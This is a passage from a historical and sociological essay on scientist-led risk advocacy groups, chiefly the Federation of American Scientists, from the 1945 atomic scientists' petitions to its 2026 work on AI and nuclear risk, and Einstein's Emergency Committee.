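# How scientist-led risk advocacy organisations keep or lose influence over generations

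## What these organisations are and how their influence can be judged

A scientist-led risk advocacy organisation is one that researchers set up or lead to change public policy on a danger connected with their own field. The first ones appeared in the United States in the autumn of 1945, when scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb began telling the public and Congress what it could do. Later ones worked on nuclear testing, missile defence and nuclear war. In the 1970s biologists raised a similar alarm about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, and since 2000 artificial intelligence researchers and people around them have founded similar organisations. Most of these organisations work on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of a nuclear war, up to human extinction. Some have lasted eighty years while others closed within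 five or six, and it is not obvious that the ones that lasted achieved more.

Scientists who set up an advocacy organisation ask for a hearing because they know the danger at first hand, and in some cases because they made it. They usually have neither a large following nor an official commission. A mass movement, such as the American campaign of the early 1980s for a freeze on nuclear weapons, gets its influence from the number of its supporters, while a government advisory committee answers the questions that officials put to it. A professional society, such as the American Physical Society, exists to serve a discipline and takes up weapons policy only occasionally. In *Disrupting Science*, a study of American scientists' protest between 1945 and 1975, the sociologist Kelly Moore (2007) places scientists' advocacy groups between "purely professional" and "purely political" organisations.

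The category of scientist-led risk advocacy organisations has loose borders. The Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, which began in 1958, brought together scientists from Washington University and members of religious, women's and labour groups. It gave out facts about radioactive fallout but declined to take a position on nuclear testing. The Society for Social Responsibility in Science, a largely pacifist group that began in 1949, rejected the idea that scientists have any special standing, though Moore points out that it was still a scientists' group. Its members refused work they considered destructive and held that a scientist faces the same moral choice as anybody else.

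### The failed petitions of 1945

Scientists in the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, were the first to claim a right to be heard on these grounds. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 and urged both to talk to the Soviet Union before an arms race began, but Churchill responded by suggesting that Bohr be locked up.

On 11 June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, completed *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) for the Secretary of War. They claimed no authority on national or international policy, but felt obliged to speak because they were "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind knew nothing about. They argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because other countries already understood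 the basic physics. They also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control the weapon, and that it would be better to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Even if an arms race was coming anyway, they wrote, the United States should want it to start late, after building up a stockpile.

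Five days later the government's own scientific panel, four physicists including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, reported on the use of the bomb. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They did recommend telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand, which went partway towards Franck's position. They also disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems, much as Franck's group had. The two groups differed in who chose the question, and an advocate can raise matters that an adviser's instructions omit. Officials asked whether a demonstration could be as effective as bombing cities in making Japan surrender. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, Frank von Hippel (2024),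 a Princeton physicist who later took part in several arms control campaigns, objects that this left out what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack.

Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction and sat on Franck's committee, then tried to reach the president directly. On 17 July, in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Sixty-nine colleagues at Chicago signed with him. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) describes what happened to the petition. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that it go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves, and Groves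 did not send it on until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret, and neither the secretary nor Truman saw it. At Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, military authorities had already stopped the collection of signatures on the ground that the petition implied that a usable bomb existed. Few people on the project knew enough to sign a petition, because Groves let workers know only what their jobs required.

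Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) observe in *Once More Into the Breach* that the physicists' wartime efforts were all secret and all failed. Secrecy can't fully explain the failures, because the official panel considered and rejected a demonstration of the bomb, and more than 80 percent of Americans approved of the bombing in the days after Hiroshima. But scientists could now speak publicly, and they formed groups at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and elsewhere. By the end of 1945, their campaign for civilian control of atomic energy had helped to stall a War Department bill in Congress.

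Succession is the passing of leadership, knowledge and contacts from the founders to people who did not share the founding experience. One difficulty is that the founders of 1945 could say they had built the atomic bomb, and their successors can't. Mian and colleagues, who helped to found the Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction in 2020, concede that they did not invent the bomb and that few American physicists now have much to do with nuclear weapons. They think physicists have nevertheless inherited a special credibility on the subject, "perhaps more than we deserve".

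### What to follow in each case

Influence means a change in a decision, law, treaty or public debate that one can trace at least partly to the organisation's work. Tracking an organisation's funding, purpose, access and credibility can help explain its influence, though the evidence on these four factors varies in quality.

Funding leaves the most reliable evidence. Budgets and grant records show who paid, and whether the organisation had a patron, meaning a person, foundation or company whose money it could not easily replace. Together with membership figures, they also show when an organisation has entered dormancy, a period in which it has almost no staff, money or activity but may still be revived.

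Founding statements, meeting agendas and publications are evidence of an organisation's purpose. Organisations often take on new subjects. This is broadening when they deliberately add subjects while keeping the founding one, and mission drift when they gradually move away from the founding problem, usually towards whatever attracts money or attention. The two can look alike on paper, so it helps to check whether the founding problem still gets staff and money. Mission statements can also be misleading. According to Moore, fear of anti-communist investigators in the 1950s and early 1960s shaped scientists' insistence that their work was "apolitical", so a modest statement of aims from those years may reflect caution more than purpose.

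Access is regular contact with the officials who make decisions, and it does not guarantee influence. In 1967 President Johnson's own science advisers told him that a proposed missile defence would be easy to defeat and would provoke a Soviet build-up, but he decided to deploy it anyway. One route to access is Track Two diplomacy, unofficial talks between well-connected private individuals from rival states. The most useful evidence of its influence is testimony from the people it was meant to persuade. Von Hippel cites two Soviet witnesses. Eduard Shevardnadze, Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign minister, traced the "new thinking" in Soviet foreign policy to a manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955. In a report he drafted in 1972, Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, attributed that year's treaty on missile defences to informal talks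 between scientists. He had helped to organise some of those talks, so he was well informed but also had a stake in crediting them.

An organisation has credibility when officials, other scientists and the public believe it on matters of fact, including those who disagree with its aims. Surveys tend to measure something else. In a 2020 survey, two-thirds of Americans agreed that no country should be allowed to have nuclear weapons, but that does not show whether they would believe a physicist's account of how a missile defence fails. It is stronger evidence of credibility when opponents accept an organisation's figures. Moore argues that activist scientists, by airing their disputes in public, helped to weaken scientists' authority to make unchallenged claims, even as scientific knowledge came to count for more in politics. If she is right, advocacy uses up some of the credibility it depends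 on, though she also attributes the loss of authority to other causes, including thalidomide and the growth of federal regulation.

She also warns against counting only laws and treaties, because later activists use earlier failures as models or as examples of what to avoid. The Franck Report, for example, changed nothing in June 1945, but within a year the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had published a declassified version. Eugene Rabinowitch, the *Bulletin*'s founding editor, had drafted the report.

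### Four ideas from sociology

Sociologists call it goal displacement when an organisation stops pursuing the goal for which its founders created it. Robert Michels offered an explanation in 1911, after some disillusioning years in the German Social Democratic Party. Tolbert and Hiatt set out his reasoning in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*. A growing party becomes too large for its members to make decisions together, so they delegate. The delegates gain knowledge that ordinary members lack and begin to draw salaries. Losing office would then be a financial disaster for them, so they avoid anything that might lead the state to break up the party, even when the party's programme demands it.

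Robert Merton described how this can also happen through habit and pride in procedure. Officials learn to follow rules because the rules serve a purpose, and in time they follow them for their own sake. His example in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957) is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, even though it was an American expedition.

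Michels's argument depends heavily on salaries. A professor who runs a committee in the evenings loses little if it closes, so a rough prediction is that displacement for Michels's reasons should be weak among volunteer founders and stronger once paid staff take over. A study of the American printers' union, which stayed democratic for decades and paid its officials little more than its members earned, gives this some support. But the union had other unusual features, and Tolbert and Hiatt think it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

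Goal succession, a less gloomy idea, happens when an organisation that has reached its goal, or can no longer reach it, adopts another. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded in 1938 to fight polio. David Sills studied it just as the Salk vaccine was about to make polio a minor problem, and in 1957 he predicted that it would adjust successfully. Banton and Sills report in *Voluntary Associations* that he was right, and that in 1967 it was still a successful health charity, by then working on birth defects.

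The charity's finances were less encouraging. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) shows that donations peaked at more than $64 million in 1954, fell for ten years after the vaccine, and did not return to their peak until the 1980s. The charity's leaders had spent five years planning the change, using opinion surveys, and in 1958 they announced a "flexible force" against arthritis, birth defects and other conditions as well as polio. The public was unenthusiastic. By 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent, and income began to recover only in 1965, when the charity settled on birth defects alone. Sills was right about the charity's survival, but its income in 1960 would have made the change look like a failure.

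No scientists' organisation has yet seen the risk it campaigns against largely eliminated, as the March of Dimes did with polio after the Salk vaccine. For the nuclear groups, the closest parallel is the end of the Cold War, when public concern about nuclear weapons faded even though the weapons remained.

Dependence on funders is one case of a general theory that Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik published in 1978. It holds that an organisation heeds whoever controls something it needs, and does so more when that thing is harder to get elsewhere. If a research institute receives most of its income from one foundation, for example, the foundation can influence its work without giving orders. When the foundation announces a new priority, the institute's next proposal addresses it. This matters most for the years after 1970, when foundation grants became important to several of the scientists'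 groups. But an organisation can also depend on many small donors. In the 1950s the March of Dimes had no patron and relied on gifts from tens of millions of people, yet it still suffered once they all concluded that polio was over.

In 1989 the sociologist Verta Taylor asked how movements survive when they attract little attention. She studied the National Woman's Party, which had 60,000 members in the last years of the campaign for women's suffrage and 1,400 by 1952. The remaining members were isolated and rather proud of being few, but they kept the cause, its contacts and its methods alive. Taylor called this condition abeyance. When feminism revived in the 1960s, four of the ten people who signed the founding statement of the National Organization for Women came from the party. This case is a reason to take dormant organisations seriously, though a group can also stay small and faithful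 for decades without any revival.

### Selection and attribution

There are only about ten well-documented organisations to test these ideas on, and most of them are American, so the conclusions here should be tentative. Banton and Sills show similar caution in comparing four associations whose surroundings had changed, two of which adapted. They decline to say what conditions made the difference because the data are too fragmentary.

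The evidence also favours organisations that survived, because they keep archives and celebrate anniversaries, while those that fold may leave very little behind. Most of the groups that scientists founded in 1945 were defunct or avowedly apolitical by the end of the decade. Anyone who studied only the survivors might credit their survival to traits that the defunct groups may have had too. Historians of the subject also favour episodes in which scientists' work seems to have mattered. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, concentrates on nuclear testing and missile defence for this reason, and gives less attention to campaigns that led nowhere.

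Much of the record comes from participants. The Physicists Coalition reports that in the autumn of 2020 its members, then about 250, made some 400 contacts with Congress to support extending the New START treaty and oppose spending $10 million on nuclear test preparations. Mian and colleagues write that "both legislative goals were achieved", but acknowledge that the coalition was one small part of a larger mobilisation. Joe Biden, who took office in January 2021, had also campaigned on extending the treaty. The figures are therefore good evidence that the coalition was active, but weak evidence that it influenced the outcome.

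Influence on treaties is harder still to judge, because treaties have so many causes. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences. In von Hippel's account, the Pentagon had planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of American cities, and the residents revolted. Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, two senior government advisers, published an article in 1968 on the ways an attacker could fool the system. The Senate held hearings, funding for the first two sites survived only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, and the Nixon administration decided to trade the system away. Meanwhile, American scientists had been making similar arguments to their Soviet colleagues. The suburban revolt and the scientists' work were not separate causes, since Gronlund describes how physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, supplied the protesters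 with fact sheets and talks. Accounts also differ on what happened to the programme. Gronlund writes that it was cancelled in March 1969, whereas von Hippel writes that the administration moved the interceptors away from the cities and renamed the system.

A stronger claim of influence is sometimes possible, when few steps separate the scientists' work from the outcome. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped the size of underground nuclear tests, went unratified for sixteen years because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how to measure explosions. In the late 1980s a few American and Soviet physicists, including von Hippel, proposed that teams from both countries measure the same tests by both of the disputed methods. The governments did this successfully in 1988, and ratification followed in 1990. Gronlund says it is no overstatement that a few scientists were responsible.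 That is plausible for the method, but the scientists needed governments willing to try it, and their proposal would not have led to ratification if the Soviet leader had refused to admit American instruments. Von Hippel himself attributes the end of the arms race to several events, including the freeze movement and the Politburo's choice of Gorbachev in 1985.

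## The Federation of American Scientists

In the autumn of 1945, local groups of scientists from the bomb project merged to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It became the Federation of American Scientists in 1946. Jeremy Stone, a later president, told Spencer (1995) in *Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995* that the new name kept the initials and let in more scientists. Stone called the federation the "action arm" of the atomic scientists' movement and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* its educational arm. The federation has since been a physicists' lobby, a nearly empty shell, a one-man office and a policy institute with an annual income of $29 million.

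### Civilian control of atomic energy

The War Department's May-Johnson bill reached Congress in October 1945. It would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit, and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. The House Military Affairs Committee held one day of hearings, then added a second after scientists protested, so that critics, including Szilard, could testify. Young physicists took leave from their laboratories, opened an office in Washington and gave legislators informal lessons in nuclear physics. They also recruited dozens of labour, religious and civic organisations to a National Committee on Atomic Information. Their main ally was Brien McMahon, a first-term senator who chaired a new committee on atomic energy, which took on the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser. McMahon introduced a rival bill in December.

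The mood in Congress hardened in early 1946, after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board that could review everything the new commission did. The scientists and their allies asked the public to write in. Tens of thousands of letters arrived, and Vandenberg settled for a liaison committee confined to military matters. Truman signed McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

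The Act gave the scientists a commission of five full-time civilians, which took over the bomb project's plants and materials, but it gave them very little on secrecy. Its category of "restricted data" covered almost all information about weapons and fissile material, whoever produced it, and the maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States was death. The Act largely barred the exchange of such information with other countries, including Britain, and required the FBI to investigate people who would see it. A domestic law also could not achieve the federation's larger aim, an "effective and workable system of world control". This was the first aim in its constitution, which the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Public Interest Report* (1995) reprinted for the fiftieth anniversary. The American proposal for such a system stalled at the United Nations before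 the end of 1946.

In the encyclopedia article *Federation of American Scientists*, Adam Briggle calls the civilian commission a major success but finds the federation's share in it difficult to assess. Truman had also turned against the War Department's bill, and McMahon wanted to make atomic energy his own subject. The second day of hearings and Vandenberg's retreat are easier to trace to the scientists, because in both cases officials changed a specific decision after a protest.

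### From thirty chapters to two

After about 1948 the federation's members vigorously defended scientists' civil liberties but sought less and less say in policy. The federation's agenda for January 1953 still began with international control of weapons, but also included passports and visas, free inquiry in laboratories, and changes to the federal loyalty programme. According to the federation's *The Early FAS and the FBI*, the FBI meanwhile built up a stack of folders on the group, which the historian Jessica Wang and others later obtained through freedom of information requests.

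In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that scientists had campaigned for, suspended the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the most famous of them. He had directed Los Alamos and then chaired the commission's scientific advisory committee. The charges cited his left-wing associations before and during the war and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb in 1949. A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commissioners upheld the decision by four votes to one. The dissenter on each panel was its only scientist.

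Oppenheimer did not belong to the federation, but Briggle thinks the case weakened scientists politically by attacking their image of trustworthiness and independence. Some scientists still remembered it in 1959, when David Hill, a former chairman of the federation, testified against making Lewis Strauss secretary of commerce. Strauss had chaired the commission during the case, and the Senate narrowly rejected him.

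Many leading physicists gained better access to government in these years. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee in November 1957. Its members saw classified information and could put their case to the president in person rather than through a newsletter. In 1965 Alice Kimball Smith, the historian of the scientists' movement, observed that scientists close to power tended to dismiss the federation as less effective than their own direct pressure. She thought they undervalued it, because its ability to mobilise opinion in a crisis had often strengthened their position. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said in 1963, when the federation had no full-time staff, that no other group so truly represented the conscience of the American scientist.

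The advisers' access lasted only as long as the president wanted it. Some current and former members of the committee publicly opposed missile defence and a supersonic airliner, both of which the Nixon administration supported, and Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. Two physicists who had served on it, Herbert York and Marvin Goldberger, chaired the federation in the 1970s.

The federation had nearly disappeared by 1970. Its former general counsel, Daniel Singer, recalls in the federation's *FAS in the 1960s* that around 1960 it had some 2,000 members and volunteers put out a newsletter eight to ten times a year. It supported a test ban treaty and a federal arms control agency, and the country had both by the end of 1963, but neither success brought in money. The federation had about thirty chapters in the 1950s, but by 1970 only those in Boston and southern California were left. Its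 budget for 1969 was roughly $7,000.

The chairmanship had changed hands almost every year, and William Higinbotham, who held it first in 1946, returned for a third term twenty years later. The federation's goals stayed much the same, as Michels's argument would predict for unpaid leaders. But no one was responsible for raising money or finding successors to the founders.

### Stone and a telephone

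Jeremy Stone, a mathematician, spent the 1960s arguing against missile defences. In 1964 a private study group of Americans and Russians offered him $1,000 to present a paper on the subject. From 1966 to 1970 he and his wife, who learned Russian for the purpose, went to Moscow every year at their own expense so that he could lecture there. In 1970 he became the federation's president and, according to his obituary in the Valley News, its first full-time employee in more than twenty years. He remained its only full-time employee for the next five years.

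Stone began by abolishing the chapters. The two that survived became independent organisations, including the Boston chapter, which already called itself the Union of Concerned Scientists. The federation now had a national membership that paid dues to a single office. In 1971 a separate fund began to take tax-deductible gifts for research and education, which left the federation itself free to lobby. Stone wrote almost all of a monthly newsletter that covered scientific subjects in depth and included pointed editorials. He had borrowed the idea from his father, the journalist I. F. Stone, who published his own weekly. He also recruited famous scientists as sponsors, including as many as 57 Nobel laureates, and testified before congressional committees on missile defence and other subjects. Membership grew by 450 percent between 1970 and 1974, and in 1974 the federation acquired its first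 permanent Washington headquarters since the late 1940s.

Critics said privately that the federation was just "Jeremy and a telephone", and Jeremy Stone largely agreed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Interest Report* (2016). He worked from one room and regularly got sponsors or the executive committee to approve his petitions and testimony, a practice he continued for thirty years. This arrangement dealt with the problem of succession, because Stone, who was nine when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, could speak to Congress with the names of people who had built it on his letterhead.

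Stone combined advocacy with recruitment in a campaign that began in 1975. He criticised the president of the National Academy of Sciences for doing nothing to help dissident scientists during a visit to Moscow, and by his account about 250 of the academy's 1,000 members wrote to support him. The federation then sent a letter to 125,000 American scientists, asking them to press their professional societies to set up human rights committees and inviting them to join the federation. Stone told Spencer that all the societies set up committees, and that only the physicists' society had had one before. The campaign was already a move away from nuclear weapons, and some members questioned whether the federation should be involved.

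There is good evidence that officials took Stone seriously. Nixon's White House put him on its list of enemies. In a classified cable in 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the embassy in Tokyo that the federation was "legitimate and prestigious" and Stone a "highly regarded lobbyist". The federation quotes the cable in an obituary. Kissinger had no need to flatter Stone in a classified cable, though the two had known each other since the 1964 study group.

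In its anniversary report, the federation calls Stone a major instigator of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and lists this among its achievements of the previous 25 years. But Stone told Spencer that he stopped working on the treaty in 1970, when the official talks began. He took over the federation that same year, so he made most of whatever contribution he made as a private citizen paying his own fares. He also doubted that the Soviet scientists had needed much persuading. He thought they understood the argument early and changed their tone once it was safe to do so in Moscow.

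### Working with Velikhov

In 1980 the Soviet authorities exiled the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. When they refused Stone a visa to visit him, the federation broke off all dealings with the Soviet Union for three years, a strange position for a disarmament group. Reagan's March 1983 proposal for a space-based missile defence ended the boycott. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, formed a committee of Soviet scientists, which wrote to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds about missile defence. Stone and Frank von Hippel, then the federation's chairman, replied that they had not. The two travelled to Moscow later that year, and Stone insisted on raising Sakharov's case at every meeting. In Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, von Hippel says that Stone was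 the driving force behind the visit.

Velikhov became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985 and announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests that August. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three of the participants, describes what followed. At a conference in Copenhagen that autumn, Velikhov proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, and von Hippel offered to look for Western groups that might support it. In May 1986 the two men held a workshop in Moscow. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, suggested that Americans and Soviets jointly run seismic stations around each other's test sites. Velikhov spent a weekend getting official approval, then signed an agreement with the council. American seismologists arrived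 in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July.

The federation had supplied the contacts and helped convene the meeting, while the council was the American partner in the agreement and ran the project. In August the House of Representatives voted for a moratorium on all but the smallest tests, provided that the Soviet Union did the same. Christopher Paine, who worked on the measure as a congressional aide, had attended a Moscow workshop, and he too had once been on the federation's staff. The Senate took another six years to pass a test moratorium.

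From 1987 the federation and the Soviet committee ran a joint study of how to detect warheads and verify their dismantlement. One member, Steve Fetter, showed that inspectors could estimate how much plutonium a reactor had made from trace elements in its graphite, and so check a country's declarations. An American government laboratory later confirmed that the method works, but no arms control agreement has yet used it. Congress ordered the Department of Energy to do its own study of dismantlement. The department questioned the value of the scientists' approach when nobody knew how large the Soviet stockpile was, but did not rebut it.

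A later series of workshops, which the federation organised with the council and a Soviet foreign ministry official, had a much larger result. At the Washington workshop in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy that his country dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted and sold 500 tons of uranium from some 20,000 warheads, which supplied about half the fuel used by American nuclear power plants. The federation's part was to help organise the workshop where Neff proposed the idea to an official who could act on it.

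### Staff, foundations and Stone's departure

From the mid-1980s the federation relied less on famous scientists and more on analysts and journalists. By the 1990s it had about a dozen staff, including John Pike on missile defence, Steven Aftergood on government secrecy and Lora Lumpe on arms sales. It also worked on a wide range of subjects. Its 1995 anniversary report covers animal disease, drug policy, food supply, climate change, and campaigns against the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and the Shining Path in Peru.

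Money does not explain much of this. Stone followed his own interests, and he asked donors for a reserve partly so that the federation could choose subjects "not yet ripe for foundation appeals". He also wanted the reserve to cover gaps between grants. After the Cold War, he reported "so much disarray in the foundation world" over global security, just as funding for several of his staff was running out.

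The danger of depending on one man became clear in 1999. Stone suggested in his memoir that a Manhattan Project scientist had spied for the Soviet Union, then told a reporter that the man was Philip Morrison, a founder and former chairman of the federation. The evidence was very weak. The Nation's *Of Scientists and Spies* points out that the supposed spy was a veteran of the Spanish Civil War, whereas Morrison had had polio and could hardly have fought in it. Stone retracted the charge, then brought his lawyer to an executive committee meeting and repeated it. He and the chairman described his departure in 2000 as a retirement, though scientists and funders had been asking for a public rebuke.

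Under his successor, Henry Kelly, the federation had a budget of $3 million in fiscal 2004. About two-thirds came from foundations and one-third from government grants. Members' dues brought in $125,000, or 4 percent. According to Briggle, the federation had a little over 2,000 members at this time, about the same as in 1960, so the rapid growth of the early 1970s had not lasted.

### A policy institute

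The federation's revenue was between $1.1 million and $2.5 million a year from fiscal 2011 to 2019, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Federation Of American Scientists*. Nearly half of the 2017 revenue came from selling assets. Revenue then rose to $28.9 million in 2022, fell to $11.5 million in 2023 and reached $29.4 million in 2024. An audit for 2024 found a material weakness in the federation's financial controls, which is perhaps unsurprising after such fast growth.

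Most of the new money had little to do with nuclear weapons. According to Grantable's *Federation of American Scientists*, 56 funders gave $53.7 million between 2020 and 2024. The Walton Family Foundation, built on the Walmart fortune, gave $18.4 million of this and is the closest thing the federation has to a patron. Some of the money may only pass through the federation, since it also hosts other groups' projects and makes grants. Government money has also grown. ProcurementExpress' *Federation of American Scientists* records $7.2 million in spending from federal awards in the 2025 audit, up from $4.2 million a year earlier.

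In his letter for the 2025 annual report, chief executive Daniel Correa calls the federation's method "policy entrepreneurship", which means helping people turn promising ideas into detailed policy proposals. His examples from 2025 include work on wildfires, extreme heat and the effects of AI on biological and nuclear risks. He also reports that the federation took over MetroLab Network, which works on science policy for states and cities. The federation gained its first chief science officer that year. Releases from the Federation of American Scientists (2026) announce an institute to protect federal data, an agenda of 432 research questions for local government and, in July, a first contract with its staff union, a branch of the International Association of Machinists.

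The federation's work on AI risk began as a project funded by the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for its 2023 letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. The institute gave the federation $1.5 million for 18 months in September 2024, according to the federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). More than 300 people attended the project's workshops. The project also published six memos, listed in the federation's *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project*. Two were on nuclear matters, including one about AI in the systems that command nuclear forces, and the others covered military uses, biology, cyber attack and artificial general intelligence.

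The final report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, came out in May 2026. It sets out three views of AI: that it is overhyped, that it is a powerful but manageable technology like electricity, or that it may lead to autonomous systems beyond human control. The analysis relies mainly on the second and third. It treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and argues that AI can raise all three at once, for example by giving attackers new abilities while leaving officials less time to respond. The report recommends more technical expertise in government, better testing, controls on access to dangerous capabilities, independent review of high-risk uses such as those close to nuclear weapons, stronger defences, and preparation for failures.

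*Converging Risks* states that its views are the authors' own, and a pause in AI development is not among its main recommendations. But the grant determined what the federation would study for 18 months, and the institute's staff were partners in the work. The grant's roughly $1 million a year is small compared with the federation's total income, though, so the federation could afford to lose this funder. The work has also outlasted the grant period. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduced a group of AI safety fellows in October, five months after the project ended with a gala at the International Spy Museum in Washington. The federation gave awards to two senators at the gala, which is evidence of access, but nobody has yet traced a law or decision to the report.

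### Broadening or drift

The founders left room for new subjects. Their constitution called atomic energy "an immediate concern" but also committed the federation to study any scientific development that might endanger peace or safety. AI fits that description well, and the federation's work on AI in nuclear command also addresses its original concern. Its research questions about housing for city governments are harder to fit under the constitution, except under the further aim of securing the benefits of science for the general welfare, which is broad enough to cover almost anything.

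The reasons for taking on new subjects have changed too. Under Stone, the federation chose its subjects first and he looked for money afterwards. In March 2026 Correa said that the federation's growth was "affording us the opportunity to broaden our focus". The federation now describes itself in two ways. *Converging Risks* opens with global catastrophic threats and the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas the standard paragraph in its press releases refers to "a broad suite of contemporary issues". In 2024 that paragraph still ended with a hope for "a safer, more equitable, and more peaceful world", but by 2026 it ended with national challenges.

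The federation's agenda has broadened, judged by whether its founding problem, nuclear weapons, still gets staff and money. *Converging Risks* lists a nuclear team of four in its acknowledgements. The Nuclear Information Project, under Hans Kristensen, continues to estimate the size of the world's nuclear arsenals and to track developments such as construction at RAF Lakenheath, a base in England to which American nuclear weapons may have returned. Journalists and other researchers, including many who take no position on disarmament, rely on the project's figures, so this small programme may now be the federation's strongest claim to credibility.

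Nuclear weapons have nevertheless become a minor part of the federation's work. Its tax filing for fiscal 2020 listed four paid officers and senior staff, including Kristensen and also Aftergood, who ran the work on secrecy. The 2024 filing lists seven, none with a nuclear title, and the federation's website no longer lists government secrecy among its initiatives.

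## The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the Emergency Committee

The federation was one of several bodies that came out of the scientists' movement of 1945. Scientists in Chicago published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December, and in May 1946 Albert Einstein became chairman of a new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. Historian Lawrence Wittner's *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* describes the committee as the movement's fundraising and policymaking arm. The committee closed after five years, despite having Einstein's name and thousands of donors. The *Bulletin* is still publishing, though it has been short of money for much of its history.

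### Einstein's million-dollar appeal

In May 1946, Einstein made his first public appeal, for $200,000. By November the target was $1 million, or about $10 million in 2021 dollars according to Mian and colleagues. The other trustees included Szilard, Harold Urey, Hans Bethe and Linus Pauling. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) lists six "statements of fact" that the committee wanted the public to learn. Three were technical: bombs would become cheap and plentiful, there was no military defence against them, and other countries could work out how to make them. The other three were political judgements, on which physicists had no special authority: preparing for atomic war was futile, any new war would be an atomic one and destroy civilisation, and the only solution was international control and eventually the end of war.

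The committee hired a professional fundraiser, Harold Oram, who sent letters over Einstein's signature. In one, Einstein (1947) told recipients that "there is no secret and there is no defense" and asked for help with a "great educational task". The trustees spent some of the money on leaflets, lectures and films, and passed some to other groups, including the federation and the *Bulletin*. By March 1948 people had subscribed almost $500,000, half the target, though this may include pledges that donors never paid. About 15,000 Americans had donated by that May.

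By then the committee had changed its message. The trustees met in Princeton in the summer of 1947 to review their first year, and TIME's *ATOMIC AGE* (1947) reported that they were unhappy with it. Urey expected no progress in the United Nations talks on atomic energy, and thought war was inevitable once the Soviet Union could make bombs. The trustees called for a "supranational government" strong enough to keep the peace, and added that "nothing less is realistic". TIME observed that they had not looked much further into whether this was politically possible.

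Einstein, the committee's chairman, had wanted a world government since September 1945, and the committee was moving towards his view. Others in the movement had doubts about the timing. Eugene Rabinowitch, the *Bulletin*'s editor, had written in an early statement for the Chicago scientists that a world government was unlikely to arrive before the arms race became acutely dangerous, so controlling atomic weapons was the urgent task. In July 1947 Einstein drafted a letter telling donors that talks confined to atomic energy could not produce a lasting solution. They had given to an education fund, and he was now asking them to support a particular political programme as well.

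The trustees themselves could not agree on that programme, and only eight of the twelve signed a policy statement in April 1948. The next month Oram advised them to stop fundraising at the end of June, because donors in this field pay for a point of view and the committee could no longer settle on one. Oram had a reason to blame the trustees, since his own campaign was only halfway to its target, but the four missing signatures support his explanation. So does the fact that money was still coming in. The April statement had already raised about $20,000 by post, and Oram expected the committee to have enough in the bank to last the year.

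The groups that depended on the Emergency Committee had less money in reserve. In December 1947 a Berkeley committee that corresponded with foreign scientists complained that a shortage of funds made efficient work impossible, and asked whether it should start raising its own money.

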